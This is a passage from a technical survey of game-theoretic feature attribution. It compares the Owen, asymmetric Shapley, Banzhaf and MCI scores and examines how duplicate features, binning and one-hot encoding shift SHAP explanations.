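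The method is fast because it draws one background row with each coalition. A more obvious procedure would average the model's output over the whole background data set for each coalition drawn. With 10,000 draws and 10,000 rows, that takes 100 million comparisons, while the joint draws take 10,000. In both cases, the error is proportional to one over the square root of the number of draws.

Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko had already used joint draws for the ordinary Shapley value. The 2023 paper extends them to groups and proves that they converge if the model's output has finite variance on the artificial cases.

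In the product game with {A, C} and {B}, a draw for C gives 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. The standard error of C's estimated score is about 0.04 after 100 draws and 0.004 after 10,000. A hundred draws would be too few to rank features with similar scores. Since the algorithm estimates each feature separately, the sampled scores may not add up exactly to the prediction minus the average.

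### The Owen value among other indices

*Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compares the Owen value with other ways of assigning credit in a game. The Owen value satisfies efficiency and the null-player axiom, and renaming the features does not change their scores as long as the partition uses the new names too. It does not satisfy symmetry. Although two features that contribute equally to every coalition get equal scores when they are in the same group, they can get different scores when they are in different groups, as B and C do when C is grouped with A.

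Whether this is a flaw in the Owen value depends on where the groups come from. In Owen's setting, the groups are alliances that exist before the bargaining starts, so a player's share can reasonably depend on its allies. With features, the analyst creates the groups, so unequal scores for equal features need a justification from outside the game, such as a shared source or strong dependence among the grouped features.

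The two-step Shapley value, an alternative that Miroshnikov and colleagues also discuss, keeps the groups but divides credit differently inside them. It first computes each member's Shapley value as if only its own group existed. It then takes the difference between the group's score in the quotient game and the sum of these values, and splits it equally among the members. Because the calculations within and between groups are separate, the example with 50 features needs about 530 terms per score instead of 8,192.

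However, the equal split can give credit to an irrelevant feature. Suppose a model multiplies A and B, and an irrelevant feature D is in B's group. Neither B nor D is worth anything without A, so they share the group's 1/2 equally. D therefore gets 1/4, whereas the Owen value gives it nothing.

Another alternative is to remove one feature from the full set and record the drop in value. In the product game, this leave-one-out score is 1 for A and 0 for both B and C, because either copy can replace the other. Owen scores therefore do not predict the effect of deleting a single feature. With the groups {A} and {B, C}, each copy scores 1/4, but deleting either one leaves the value unchanged.

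Naudot and colleagues illustrate the choice with a fraud detector built on synthetic data. Location mismatch, foreign IP address and VPN use all describe a suspicious login, so they form one group, while the transaction amount and the hour stay outside it. They recommend ordinary single-feature scores for finding the signals the model is most sensitive to, the Owen value when several signals belong to one channel of evidence, and a single group score when only the channel matters. In a second example, which predicts a disease from symptoms, the Shapley and Owen values rank the symptoms differently. The examples show that the choice matters, but they can't show which index is more accurate because neither has a known correct division of credit.

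*Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) uses the Owen value to give past electricity demand the same standing as each external factor. Its model predicts demand from these external factors and from demand on the past seven days. The paper treats the seven days as one group, then divides the group's score among them. Without grouping, past demand would enter the game as seven players, and its combined score would depend on how many intervals the week was divided into.

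## Changing the rule of division so that copies matter less

Grouping limits the effect of copies, but someone has to decide which features belong together. Another approach is to leave the features ungrouped and change the formula that divides the credit. For a fixed set of players, only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms, and the attributions it gives can change when a copy of a feature is added to the data set. Any formula unaffected by copies must therefore break at least one axiom.

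### Joining orders that follow causes

The symmetry axiom requires copies to share credit equally. Christopher Frye, Colin Rowat and Ilya Feige argue in *Asymmetric Shapley values* that this is often undesirable. If two features add the same amount to every coalition and neither is a null player, the usual reason is that each determines the other. Someone who knows that one causes the other may want to give the cause all the credit.

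Their method averages a feature's contributions over joining orders, as the Shapley value does, but it can give the orders unequal weights that add up to 1. The scores satisfy efficiency, additivity and the null-player axiom whatever the weights. To use causal knowledge, the researchers allow only orders in which every known cause joins before its effects, and they weight these orders equally. They also describe the reverse rule, in which effects join first, for users interested in immediate causes rather than root causes.

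Kumar and colleagues apply the method to their example, in which C is a copy of B. They write that if C is known to be a causal descendant of B, C gets zero, while A and B get the same scores as they would without C. The zero is correct, since C always joins after B and adds nothing. But the claim about A and B fails if all we know is that B comes before C. Three orders then remain:

| Joining order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
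|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | a | b + I | 0 |
| B, A, C | a + I | b | 0 |
| B, C, A | a + I | b | 0 |
| Average | a + 2I/3 | b + I/3 | 0 |

If C must join after B, A's score is the same as with an ordinary copy. In the game (10, 10, 30), A gets 16.67 and B gets 13.33, although both would get 15 without C. When B joins before A, C can join before or after A, but when A joins before B, C can only come last. Adding C therefore makes orders with B ahead of A twice as common as orders with A ahead of B.

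With more copies, if B must join before the other k − 1, A can still take any of the k + 1 positions, so its score is a + kI/(k + 1), as under the ordinary Shapley value. The causal rule gives B all the credit that B and its copies would have shared, but doesn't change their total.

A and B keep their two-player scores if A joins before B in half of the orders, counted by weight. One way is to require C to join after both A and B, which leaves the orders A, B, C and B, A, C. Another is to give the order A, B, C a weight of 1/2 and the orders B, A, C and B, C, A weights of 1/4 each, which *Asymmetric Shapley values* permits in its general definition. A third is to keep B and C together, as the Owen value does. Knowing that B causes C is not a reason to choose any of these.

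*Asymmetric Shapley values* also suggests that a user with little causal knowledge could place a single known cause ahead of all other features. If B comes first, it gets b, and A gets a + I. In the game (10, 10, 30), B gets 10 and A gets 20. Without C in the data, B would not be a known cause of anything, so A and B would each get 15. Adding the copy C therefore moves half of the interaction to A, compared with a sixth under the ordinary Shapley value.

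Users of the R package shapr face the same choice. As Jullum and colleagues explain, they sort features into components and specify which components cause which. Features with no specified causal order between them share a component. If A and B are in the first component and C is in the second, A and B get 15 each. If B is in the first component and A and C are in the second, A gets 20 and B gets 10. The user can't determine where to put A from the causal link between B and C.

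### What the causal order does in practice

The method protects a feature from copies if all the copies are in a later component. *Asymmetric Shapley values* tests this kind of ordering on a neural network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The researchers required age, sex, race and native country to join before eight other features, such as education and marital status.

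Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, about 3 per cent of the model's accuracy. One of the later features, relationship, has values such as "husband", which reveal a person's sex. Sex therefore adds less when it joins after relationship than when it joins before. Adding more proxies for sex to the later features would not change its asymmetric score, because none of them could join before it. Copying one later feature could still change the scores of the others.

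If the user ranks all the features, only one joining order remains. A copy that joins after its original gets zero and changes no other score. But the whole interaction between two features goes to the one that joins second. For example, if A and B are worth 10 each alone and 30 together, A gets 10 if it joins first and 20 if it joins second.

The researchers used a complete order, by time, to explain a model that recognises epileptic seizures from one second of brain activity, recorded as 178 successive readings. After the first 25 readings, the scores based on this order fell to roughly a hundredth of their earlier size, while the ordinary Shapley values varied by less than a factor of ten over the whole recording.

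To check the scores, the researchers trained a separate model on the readings up to each point in time. The accuracy of these models closely matched the running total of the asymmetric scores, which supports interpreting each score as the accuracy gained from one more reading. As the researchers point out, each recording is an arbitrary snapshot of continuous activity, so the early readings get most of the credit only because they come first, not because the start of a recording is especially informative.

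The order matters even more in a fairness audit. The same paper simulates university admissions in which men and women apply to departments at different rates. The researchers consider department choice a legitimate influence on admission, so they let department join before gender. Gender then gets a score of almost zero if it affects admission only through department, and a clearly positive score if men also benefit from referrals that the data do not record.

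This test depends on which features the auditor treats as legitimate. In the earlier audit example, the model was f = 10A + 20C, and C was a perfect proxy for the sensitive feature B. The conditional rule gave B and C 10 each. B gets 20 if it must join before C, but zero if the auditor accepts C as a legitimate influence and puts it first. The model and the data are the same in both cases, so an organisation could hide the influence of B by persuading the auditor to accept C.

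Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to prior knowledge a significant limitation. *Asymmetric Shapley values* treats it as a consequence of the method's flexibility and advises users to include only causal relationships that an expert has verified. Exact copies may have no causal relationship to verify. If a program computes one column from another, the causal direction is clear, but a height in centimetres does not cause the same height in inches.

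### Equal weight for every coalition

The Banzhaf value, a common measure of voting power, treats copies equally and doesn't need a causal order. It is a feature's average marginal contribution over all coalitions of the other features, with the same weight for each coalition. For n features,

β(i) = [1 / 2^(n − 1)] × Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over all S that do not contain i

The Banzhaf value gives every coalition of the other features the same weight, which is equivalent to tossing a fair coin for each other feature to decide whether it is present. The Shapley value instead gives every coalition size the same total weight. With 20 features, the empty coalition has a weight of 1/20 in a Shapley value but only 1/524,288 in a Banzhaf value, so a feature's contribution on its own hardly affects its Banzhaf value.

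Suppose there are k identical B features, including the original. The chance that none of them is present is 1/2^k, and A then adds a. Otherwise A adds a + I. Its Banzhaf value is therefore

β(A) = a + (1 − 1/2^k) I

A B feature adds something only if the other k − 1 are all absent. It then adds b or b + I with equal probability, depending on whether A is present. For the k features together, this gives

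all copies together = [k / 2^(k − 1)] × (b + I/2)

The table applies these formulas to the two games from the section on copying.

| (a, b, t) | Score | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10, 30) | A | 15 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 19.38 |
| | All B copies together | 15 | 15 | 11.25 | 7.5 |
| | Sum of all scores | 30 | 32.5 | 30 | 26.88 |
| (20, 20, 30) | A | 15 | 12.5 | 11.25 | 10.63 |
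| | All B copies together | 15 | 15 | 11.25 | 7.5 |
| | Sum of all scores | 30 | 27.5 | 22.5 | 18.13 |

Under the Banzhaf value, the first copy of B leaves the combined score of the B features unchanged, but further copies reduce it. The first copy already changes A's score by a quarter of the interaction, compared with a sixth under the Shapley value.

The first copy of B doesn't change the total because, when any two players merge into one, the merged player's Banzhaf value equals the sum of their separate values. For any coalition S of the other players, each of the two has an average contribution, calculated with the other equally likely to be absent or present. These two averages sum to what the pair adds to S together. B and its copy together add as much as B does alone, so their Banzhaf values sum to B's original value.

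This property can help define the Banzhaf value. Lehrer (1988), in *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value*, derives the value from a reduction axiom about smaller games and three axioms that all semivalues satisfy. Semivalues, such as the Shapley and Banzhaf values, are rules that weight a player's contributions only by the size of the coalition. Nowak (1997), in *On an Axiomatization of the Banzhaf Value without the Additivity Axiom*, shows that Lehrer's reduction axiom can also be used to derive the Banzhaf value without assuming additivity.

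Under the Shapley value, adding two features' scores can give a different result from scoring the pair as one player. The Banzhaf value's merging property ensures that the two results match for pairs. They can still differ for larger groups, because merging two players may change a third player's score. With three copies in the game (10, 10, 30), each copy gets 3.75. If two of them merge, the merged player gets 7.5, but the third copy's score also rises to 7.5.

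### Data markets and replication robustness

The Banzhaf value has a clear advantage when players can create copies to earn more. Han and colleagues study markets where several sellers pool their data to train a model and share the buyer's payment. They call a payment rule replication robust if a seller and any number of its copies together receive no more than the seller would get without copying.

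Their main theorem covers semivalues in submodular games, the games of substitutes from the section on copying. After copying, a seller's combined payment is still a weighted sum of its average contributions to coalitions of 0, 1, 2, ... other sellers, but the weights may change. A rule is replication robust exactly when, for every size p, copying never increases the total weight on coalitions of at most p other sellers.

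Under submodularity, a seller's average contribution falls as coalitions grow. Copying under the Shapley value shifts weight to small coalitions, which increases the seller's payment. With three sellers, the Banzhaf value gives weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 to coalitions of zero, one and two other sellers. The first copy leaves these weights unchanged, and each further copy reduces all three. The Banzhaf value is therefore replication robust, but a seller's combined payment approaches zero as the number of copies grows.

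The comparison can differ in other games. When features are complements, copying lowers the total under the Shapley value too, from 15 to 13.33 in the game (10, 10, 30), for example. Explanations also involve negative contributions, which cannot arise for a copied player in a submodular game. The original adds zero to a coalition that contains its copy, so it must add at least zero to that coalition without the copy. If a feature has a Banzhaf value of −15, three extra copies raise the total to −7.5, which makes the feature seem less harmful although the model has not changed.

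Han and colleagues tested the rules on three classification tasks. One was to predict types of forest cover from map data, and the other two used sets of photographs. A coalition's value was the accuracy of a neural network trained on its members' data. In the forest task, five honest sellers had 1,000 examples each, and one dishonest seller entered the same 1,000 examples up to five times. Average contributions fell as coalitions grew. This happens in every submodular game, but it does not prove that these games were submodular.

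In all the tests, the dishonest seller's share of the payments rose with the number of copies under the Shapley value, while the Banzhaf value was robust to copying. The leave-one-out scores from the previous section were erratic because each score depends on a single comparison, which makes it sensitive to randomness in training.

The researchers plotted the dishonest seller's share of all payments and say that this preserves the trend in the actual amounts. This may not be true for the first copy. In the game (20, 20, 30), the first copy leaves the B features' combined Banzhaf value at 15 but lowers A's from 15 to 12.5, so the B features' share rises from 50 to 55 per cent. If a market rescaled the Banzhaf values to pay out exactly 30, the B features would get 16.36, almost as much as the 16.67 they get under the Shapley value.

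Han and colleagues also define a Robust Shapley value, which reduces the Shapley weights on small coalitions until they equal the weight on a middle-sized one. It satisfies symmetry, additivity and the null-player axiom. In the game (20, 20, 30), it gives A and B 15 each. With one copy of B added, A gets 10 and the two B features together get 10, so a third of the total is left unassigned. A market operator could keep the remainder, but an explanation that does not attribute a third of the prediction is harder to use.

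The Banzhaf value can also leave some credit unassigned when there are no copies. If a model multiplies ten independent features with mean zero, only the full set of features has a nonzero value. Each feature's Banzhaf value is then 1/512 of the prediction, and all ten add up to about 2 per cent of it. Readers can still compare features in the same game, but they can no longer add the scores to the average prediction to recover the model's prediction.

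Penalizing redundancy may be useful when the goal is to find unusual contributors. In Han and colleagues' simulated map of possible facility sites, a site far from the others ranked higher under the Banzhaf value than under the Shapley value. But the penalty may be a mistake for a scientist who wants to know which measurements relate to a disease.

### Full credit for every copy

Suppose a researcher suspects that a biological mechanism causes a disease and measures many proteins that the mechanism affects. The proteins carry overlapping information, so each one's Shapley value falls as the researcher measures more of them. In *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020) argue that the additional measurements should not make the mechanism look less important.

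Their method, marginal contribution feature importance (MCI), applies to a whole data set rather than a single prediction. The value function v(S) measures how well a model can predict the outcome with the features in S, such as the reduction in its average error. It can never be negative or decrease when S gains a feature. The method follows from three axioms:

- Marginal contribution: a feature's importance is at least what it adds when all other features are present.
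- Elimination: removing other features can lower a feature's importance but never raise it.
- Minimalism: the scores are the smallest that satisfy the other two axioms.

To see what these axioms imply, take any set S without the feature in question, and remove every other feature outside S. In the smaller data set, the feature's importance must be at least what it adds to S. By the elimination axiom, its importance in the full data set cannot be lower than that. This holds for every S, and minimalism rules out anything above the largest of these contributions, so

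MCI(i) = the largest value of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), over all sets S

Adding a copy of a feature does not change this maximum for any existing feature. Suppose C is a copy of B. Any other feature A adds the same amount to a set containing C as to the same set with B in place of C. B adds nothing to a set that contains C, so its largest contribution comes from a set without C. The copy C also gets the same score as B.

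Catav and colleagues illustrate the problem with three independent features that are each true half the time. The outcome is true if the first feature and at least one of the other two are true. Their value function is mutual information, which measures how much the features reduce uncertainty about the outcome. The first feature has a Shapley value of 0.65, and the other two get 0.15 each. Adding three copies of the first feature lowers its value to 0.15, the same as each copy, and raises the other two to 0.18, so the most informative feature ranks last. The MCI scores for the three original features are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25, with or without the copies.

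They also tested the method on gene activity in 571 patients with one of four subtypes of breast cancer. They ranked 50 genes and compared the rankings with existing knowledge about which genes matter. They then added three copies of the top gene to the data and measured how much each method's ranking changed. The best possible score is 1 for quality and 0 for change.

| Method | Quality, top 3 | Quality, top 10 | Quality, top 20 | Change, top 3 | Change, top 10 |
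|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCI | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Shapley value | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Stand-alone value | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

With the Shapley value, the copied gene lost first place to the gene that had been third. MCI kept the top three unchanged. But a gene's stand-alone value, v({i}), did about as well as MCI and is much easier to compute. Catav and colleagues infer that these genes do not interact strongly. The experiment therefore supports giving copies full credit, but it is weak evidence for searching all possible sets for the largest contribution.

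MCI's search over sets of features matters when features are useful only together. If an outcome is true when exactly one of two independent coin tosses is heads, neither toss has any value alone, but MCI gives each full importance. However, because MCI takes a maximum, one unusual set can determine a feature's score. If the value function contains random error, the highest of thousands of estimates is likely to be too high. Catav and colleagues attribute the small changes in MCI's ranking to this kind of noise.

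*Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022) objects to the marginal contribution axiom. A feature with no connection to the outcome may help to remove noise from a feature that has one. For instance, room humidity may distort a sensor that measures a patient's temperature. Including humidity then improves the prediction, so MCI gives it importance, although humidity has no connection to the patient's illness. The paper would give humidity zero importance, because it treats a feature as important only if it has a causal connection to the outcome.

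MCI scores also do not split a total among the features. If we treat the game (10, 10, 30) as a measure of predictive power, A and B each get 20. Adding a copy of B gives all three features 20 and raises the sum from 40 to 60. The substitutes game (20, 20, 30) also gives A and B 20 each, so MCI cannot distinguish it from the original game.

MCI is even less suitable for explaining a single prediction, where contributions can be negative. It takes a feature's maximum contribution over all sets of features, including those that already contain the feature, where its contribution is zero. A feature that always lowers the prediction would therefore score zero, like an irrelevant one. Catav and colleagues do not propose MCI for this purpose. They design it for a scientist who studies a disease rather than an engineer who studies a model.

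### Merging exact copies and losing additivity

The next table shows what each rule does to the game (10, 10, 30) when C is a copy of B. The last row adds a rule that merges exact copies into one player, computes Shapley values and splits each merged player's score equally among its copies.

| Rule | A and B without C | A | B | C | Sum with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 15 and 15 | 16.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 30 |
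| Asymmetric, B before C | 15 and 15 | 16.67 | 13.33 | 0 | 30 |
| Banzhaf value | 15 and 15 | 17.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 32.5 |
| MCI | 20 and 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Merge, then split equally | 15 and 15 | 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 30 |

Only MCI and the merging rule leave A's score unchanged. MCI gives up efficiency and additivity to do this. The merging rule satisfies efficiency because the merged players' scores add up to the total. It also still gives null players zero and gives equal scores to features that contribute equally to every coalition. Only the Shapley value satisfies these three axioms and additivity, so the merging rule must violate additivity.

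Two small models show how this happens. One computes x_A max(x_B, x_C) and the other computes x_C. We explain their predictions for (1, 1, 1) using the interventional rule, with (0, 0, 0) as the only background case. In the first model's game, B or C alone adds as much as both together, so the division rule merges them. In the game for the sum of the two models, C adds something that B does not, so they remain separate.

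| Model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| x_A max(x_B, x_C) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| x_C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Scores of the two models added together | 1/2 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| x_A max(x_B, x_C) + x_C | 2/3 | 1/6 | 7/6 |

Many prediction models are sums or averages of smaller models, such as decision trees. Additivity lets an analyst compute scores for each smaller model and then add or average them to get the scores for the whole model. With the merging rule, the result could differ from the whole model's scores.

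The same example shows that the merging rule is unstable. Suppose the second model computes only a millionth of x_C. B and C are still not exact copies in the combined game, so A's score is 2/3. Removing the second model altogether changes the prediction by one part in a million, but A's score drops by a quarter, to 1/2.

Near-copies in the data have the same effect under the conditional rule. In the earlier model x_A x_B, with all features equal to 1 and an unused feature C, A gets about 0.67 if B and C have a correlation of 0.999. If the correlation is exactly 1, the rule merges them and A gets 0.50. A little rounding or measurement error in one column could switch between the two results. The analyst could merge near-copies as well, but would then need a cutoff.

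An analyst can keep additivity by choosing the groups in advance and using them for every model, as with the Owen value. But this breaks symmetry. If A, B and C are all copies of one another and the groups are {A} and {B, C}, A gets half the credit and B and C get a quarter each. The merging rule avoids this because it merges copies in each game separately, which is also why its scores are not additive across models.

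Basteck and Huettner (2023) consider additivity less normatively appealing than the other three axioms. In *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, they prove that the Shapley value is still the only possible rule for any number of players other than two if two requirements replace additivity. One is that a coalition cannot increase its members' combined score by moving value around internally in ways that leave outsiders' contributions unchanged. The other is that a coalition cannot gain by reducing its own value while every other coalition's value stays the same.

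The merging rule satisfies the other three axioms, so it must break one of these requirements too. For example, suppose A is worth 30 together with B, C or both, while A alone and every coalition without A are worth nothing. The rule merges B and C and gives A 15 and B 7.5, a total of 22.5. If the value of {A, B} falls from 30 to 27, B and C are no longer copies, so the rule gives A 19.5 and B 4.5. Lowering the value of {A, B} therefore raises the combined score of A and B to 24.

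The Shapley value prevents this kind of gain. Basteck and Huettner consider this protection important when a modeller wants certain features to look influential. But their theorem compares only games with the same players, so it does not cover a modeller who adds a copy of a feature.

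## How far encoding and unit size move scores in practice

Copying a feature adds a player. Recoding a feature's values during data preparation can also change scores, even though the players stay the same. The two effects are easy to confuse because one routine step can do both.

Some recodings don't change the scores. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel, 2021) proves that a feature's conditional Shapley value stays the same when its values are reversibly transformed and the model undoes the transformation before predicting. For example, income in dollars and the logarithm of income carry the same information, so every coalition has the same value in both versions. The same is true under the interventional rule, because the background rows go through the same transformation. But the proof assumes a fixed prediction function. Training on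 logarithms instead of dollars may produce a different function, and therefore different scores.

This result does not cover two common steps, binning and one-hot encoding. Binning a feature such as age replaces exact values with ranges like "under 50", which discards information but leaves age as one player. One-hot encoding turns one player into several by replacing a category with a column of zeros and ones for each possible value, without discarding any information.

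### Binned ages and recoded race

In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) measured how such steps affect SHAP scores. They trained XGBoost models on 2018 census survey data from Virginia. One task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, using eight features and data on 46,144 people. The other was to predict whether a person has public health insurance, using 16 features and data on 25,524 people.

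Their best-known result concerns one person in the income data. Age had the highest score, 0.99, when they used exact ages. They then grouped ages into 12 ranges of equal width and replaced each age with the median of its range, without changing the model. The score for age fell to 0.37, the fifth highest. They explain the drop with an invented loan applicant, Ann, who is 30. Few applicants in her data set are that young, so her exact age stands out, but most are under 50, so a range covering everyone under 50 would not.

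The largest shifts come from a different experiment, in which the researchers trained a new model for each way of binning age. With five or ten bins, age's rank moved by up to 20 places for some people. Where age had been the top feature, it often fell three to five places.

The income data have only eight features, so a feature can move 20 places only if the ranking counts each one-hot column separately. The size of the shift therefore depends partly on the number of players. If many one-hot columns have scores close to zero, a small change in age's score can move age past a dozen of them.

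In the same experiment, the average importance of age rose with the number of bins. This is expected if the explanations are accurate, because a model trained on three age ranges has less information about age than one trained on exact ages.

Hwang and colleagues also tried six codings of race, four with two categories and two with three. Whenever they set one group against everyone else and retrained the model, the average score for race was lower than with the original categories. When the coding separated only Asian people from the rest, race was the top feature for far fewer people, but its average score among those people was higher than before. In the most extreme case, on the insurance task, recoding race brought its importance close to zero. An organisation could therefore choose a coding that hides the role of a protected feature.

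The researchers one-hot encode race and then add up the scores of its columns. Going from four categories to two therefore both removes information and reduces the number of players that represent race. The results do not show how much of the drop in race's score comes from each change.

### A fixed model and a noise floor

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) isolates the effect of recoding more carefully. The study uses UCI Adult, a data set from the 1994 US census, and a random forest that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. Patel trained the forest once, then explained its predictions for the same 120 people with exact and with binned ages. To bin the ages, Patel divided them into three, five or ten bins, with either equal widths or roughly equal numbers of people, and replaced each age with the midpoint of its bin.

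The study compares KernelSHAP with LIME, an explanation method that fits a simple linear model to the predictions for random variations of a case. Both methods use random sampling, so their scores vary between otherwise identical runs. Patel measured this variation by explaining the unbinned data several times with different random seeds. The median change in KernelSHAP's age score between two runs was about 0.04 percentage points of predicted probability. The table compares this variation with the effect of binning on KernelSHAP.

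| Bins for age | Median change in age score (percentage points) | Multiple of noise floor | People whose predicted class changed | Large score change, same class | Median rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 2.15 | 59 | 5.8% | 94% | 0.979 |
| 5, equal width | 0.33 | 9.1 | 1.7% | 73% | 0.993 |
| 10, equal width | 0.12 | 3.4 | 0.8% | 52% | 1.000 |
| 3, equal numbers | 0.62 | 17 | 1.7% | 90% | 0.993 |
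| 5, equal numbers | 0.36 | 9.9 | 3.3% | 85% | 0.993 |
| 10, equal numbers | 0.09 | 2.4 | 0.8% | 45% | 1.000 |

Between 45 and 94 per cent of people had a large change in their age score even though their predicted class stayed the same. A change counts as large if it was bigger than 95 per cent of the changes that came from rerunning KernelSHAP on the same data. This is a low threshold because KernelSHAP varied little between runs. With ten bins, the typical change was only about a tenth of a percentage point, which few readers of a chart would notice. With three bins of equal width, it was about two percentage points, or 5 per cent of the sum of the scores' absolute values.

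Binning barely changed the feature rankings. The last column gives the Spearman correlation between the rankings before and after binning, where 1 means no change. For the median person, the top three features also stayed the same in every condition.

This need not contradict Hwang and colleagues, because a rank correlation changes little when only one feature moves far. If one feature out of 12 drops from first to fifth and the four below it each move up a place, the correlation is still 0.93. A move of two places by one feature would produce a value of 0.979. With three bins of equal width, age moved by at least one place for 80 per cent of people.

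The two studies also differ in what they rank and report. Patel gave KernelSHAP 12 columns, one per feature, while Hwang and colleagues' largest shifts come from a longer list of one-hot columns. Patel reports medians, and Hwang and colleagues emphasise extreme cases. Retraining also increased the change in Patel's smaller test with 60 people. The median change was about twice as large with a second forest trained on binned ages as with the frozen forest and the same number of bins.

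LIME's scores changed by more than its noise in only two of the six conditions, both with three bins. On a common scale, binning moved KernelSHAP's age score 3 to 14 times as much as LIME's. But LIME's scores varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as KernelSHAP's between repeated runs, so the smaller effect of binning doesn't make LIME more reliable. Part of the difference in binning's effect may come from how the methods define a score. Efficiency requires Shapley scores to account for any change in the prediction or the average prediction, whereas a LIME coefficient is a slope, which can stay the same when the level of the predictions shifts.

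These results come from one feature, one data set and one type of model. Measuring a noise floor is still worth doing in other studies, because without it LIME's small changes in the other four conditions would have looked like effects of binning.

### A different input to the same model

Freezing the model suggests that any change in the scores must come from the explanation method. Patel proves that this is wrong for KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP's artificial cases combine the person being explained with a background row. Let q be the function that replaces an age with its bin's midpoint. It affects only the age column, so binning an artificial case gives the same result as binning the person and the background row first and then combining them. Binning therefore commutes with the construction of the artificial cases:

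KernelSHAP(f with binning, x, background) = KernelSHAP(f, q(x), q)

The left side describes a model that bins age before it predicts, and the right side describes the original model with a binned person and binned background data. Patel checked the equation on 12 people, using two ways of binning, and found no difference between the two sides.

In Hwang and colleagues' example of loan applicants, Ann is 30, Bob and Dan are 40, and Cat is 50. If a model adds two points per year of age, the interventional rule gives each applicant an age score of twice the difference between their age and the average age. If the analyst then bins the ages under 50 by replacing them with their median, 40, the average rises from 40 to 42.5.

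| | Exact age | Score | Age after binning | Score | Change in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 30 | −20 | 40 | −5 | +20 |
| Bob and Dan | 40 | 0 | 40 | −5 | 0 |
| Cat | 50 | +20 | 50 | +15 | 0 |

Ann's score shrinks because the second explanation is about a 40-year-old. Bob's score changes even though the model receives the same age and makes the same prediction for him. His score is measured against the background data, where binning has made the average applicant older. This helps explain why Patel found so many changed scores but so few changed predictions.

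The binned and unbinned explanations are therefore correct answers to two different questions. Hwang and colleagues present their fixed-model result as evidence that one model can have different explanations after routine preprocessing. The evidence is sound, but it does not show that one game can have two sets of Shapley values. Their own check supports this distinction. They tested whether the scores in the fixed-model experiments still added up to the model's original decision. With binned ages, they did for at least 89 per cent of people, depending on the number of bins. For the rest, the scores explained a different decision from the one the model had originally made.

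Patel treats the two sources of change as inseparable in any experiment that freezes a model and bins its inputs. The practical danger remains, because an applicant who receives the binned explanation cannot know that it describes someone else. An auditor can avoid this by requiring the explanation to use exactly the inputs the model received when it made the decision. If the model was trained on age ranges and uses them in practice, the binned explanation is the right one.

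The proof covers the interventional rule. Under the conditional rule the two sides can differ, because an exact age can reveal more about a person's other features than an age range does.

### One category as many players

One-hot encoding causes a different problem because it can record the same fact in two columns. Hwang and colleagues give the example of a medical model with the columns "smoker = yes" and "smoker = no". Each column determines the other, so under the conditional rule the second acts as an exact copy of the first, even though its values are reversed. A chart may then list both columns as important.

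With more than two categories, the columns are not copies of one another, but they still share information. Suppose a model predicts A × h, where A is a number with mean zero and h is 2 for people in the north and −1 for people in the south or east. The three regions are equally common, and region is independent of A. The model predicts 24 for a person in the north with A = 12, and its average prediction is zero.

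Neither A nor region predicts anything alone, so they get 12 each when treated as two players. With one-hot columns, the value of a coalition that contains A depends on how far its columns narrow down the region. Knowing "north = 1" identifies the region as north, so the coalition is worth 24. Knowing both "south = 0" and "east = 0" does the same, so that coalition is also worth 24. Knowing only "south = 0" leaves north and east, where h averages 0.5, so the coalition is worth 6.

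Many analysts use dummy encoding, which leaves out one column because the others determine it. The table gives the conditional Shapley values for each version of the same model.

| Players that represent region | A | Region in total |
|---|---|---|
| Region as one player | 12 | 12 |
| North, south and east | 15 | 9 |
| North and south | 13 | 11 |
| South and east | 10 | 14 |

The predictions and the information are the same in every row, but region ranks below A in the second and third rows and above it in the fourth. The last two rows differ only because the analyst dropped a different column. If "north" is missing, identifying this person's region requires both remaining columns, so they act partly as complements and their total rises.

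Amoukou and colleagues prove that if the columns encoding a category form one player, the category and the other features get the same scores as they would without encoding. They therefore call the usual practice of adding up the columns' scores generally unjustified. Treating the columns as one player gives the quotient game from the section on grouping, and the partition is uncontroversial because the columns came from one feature.

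The error can be seen in a linear model with three numeric features and a three-valued category that determines their coefficients. The coefficient of the first numeric feature, for instance, is 1, −5 or 6. For a single case, the category's summed score changed sign between one-hot and dummy encoding, and often had the opposite sign from the true score. The scores of the numeric features changed as well. Across 1,000 cases, the errors were almost always large, and dummy encoding did much worse than one-hot. A model like this shows the problem at its worst, because the category interacts with every other feature.

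The effect was smaller on real data. The researchers trained a random forest on four categorical features from UCI Adult: marital status, type of employer, race and education. For 5,000 people, they compared adding up the scores of a feature's columns with treating those columns as one player. The ranking of the four features changed for 10 per cent of the people. In their example chart, education is important when the scores are added up but unimportant when the columns form one player.

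The 10 per cent is a rough figure. In *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations*, an earlier version of the same work, Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün (2021) report computing these scores with TreeSHAP's algorithm for tree models. According to the later paper, this algorithm is inaccurate when features depend on each other. In a test with five features and correlations of 0.7, its average relative error was 3.31, compared with 0.90 for the researchers' own method.

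The interventional rule does not fix the problem with summing the encoded columns' scores. To value a coalition that contains "north" but not "south", it may combine the "north" column of a northerner with the "south" column of a southerner, which describes someone who lives in two regions. The scores then depend on the model's predictions for such people. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls adding up the encoded columns' interventional scores "a common misconception" and recommends a coalitional value modelled on the Owen value instead.

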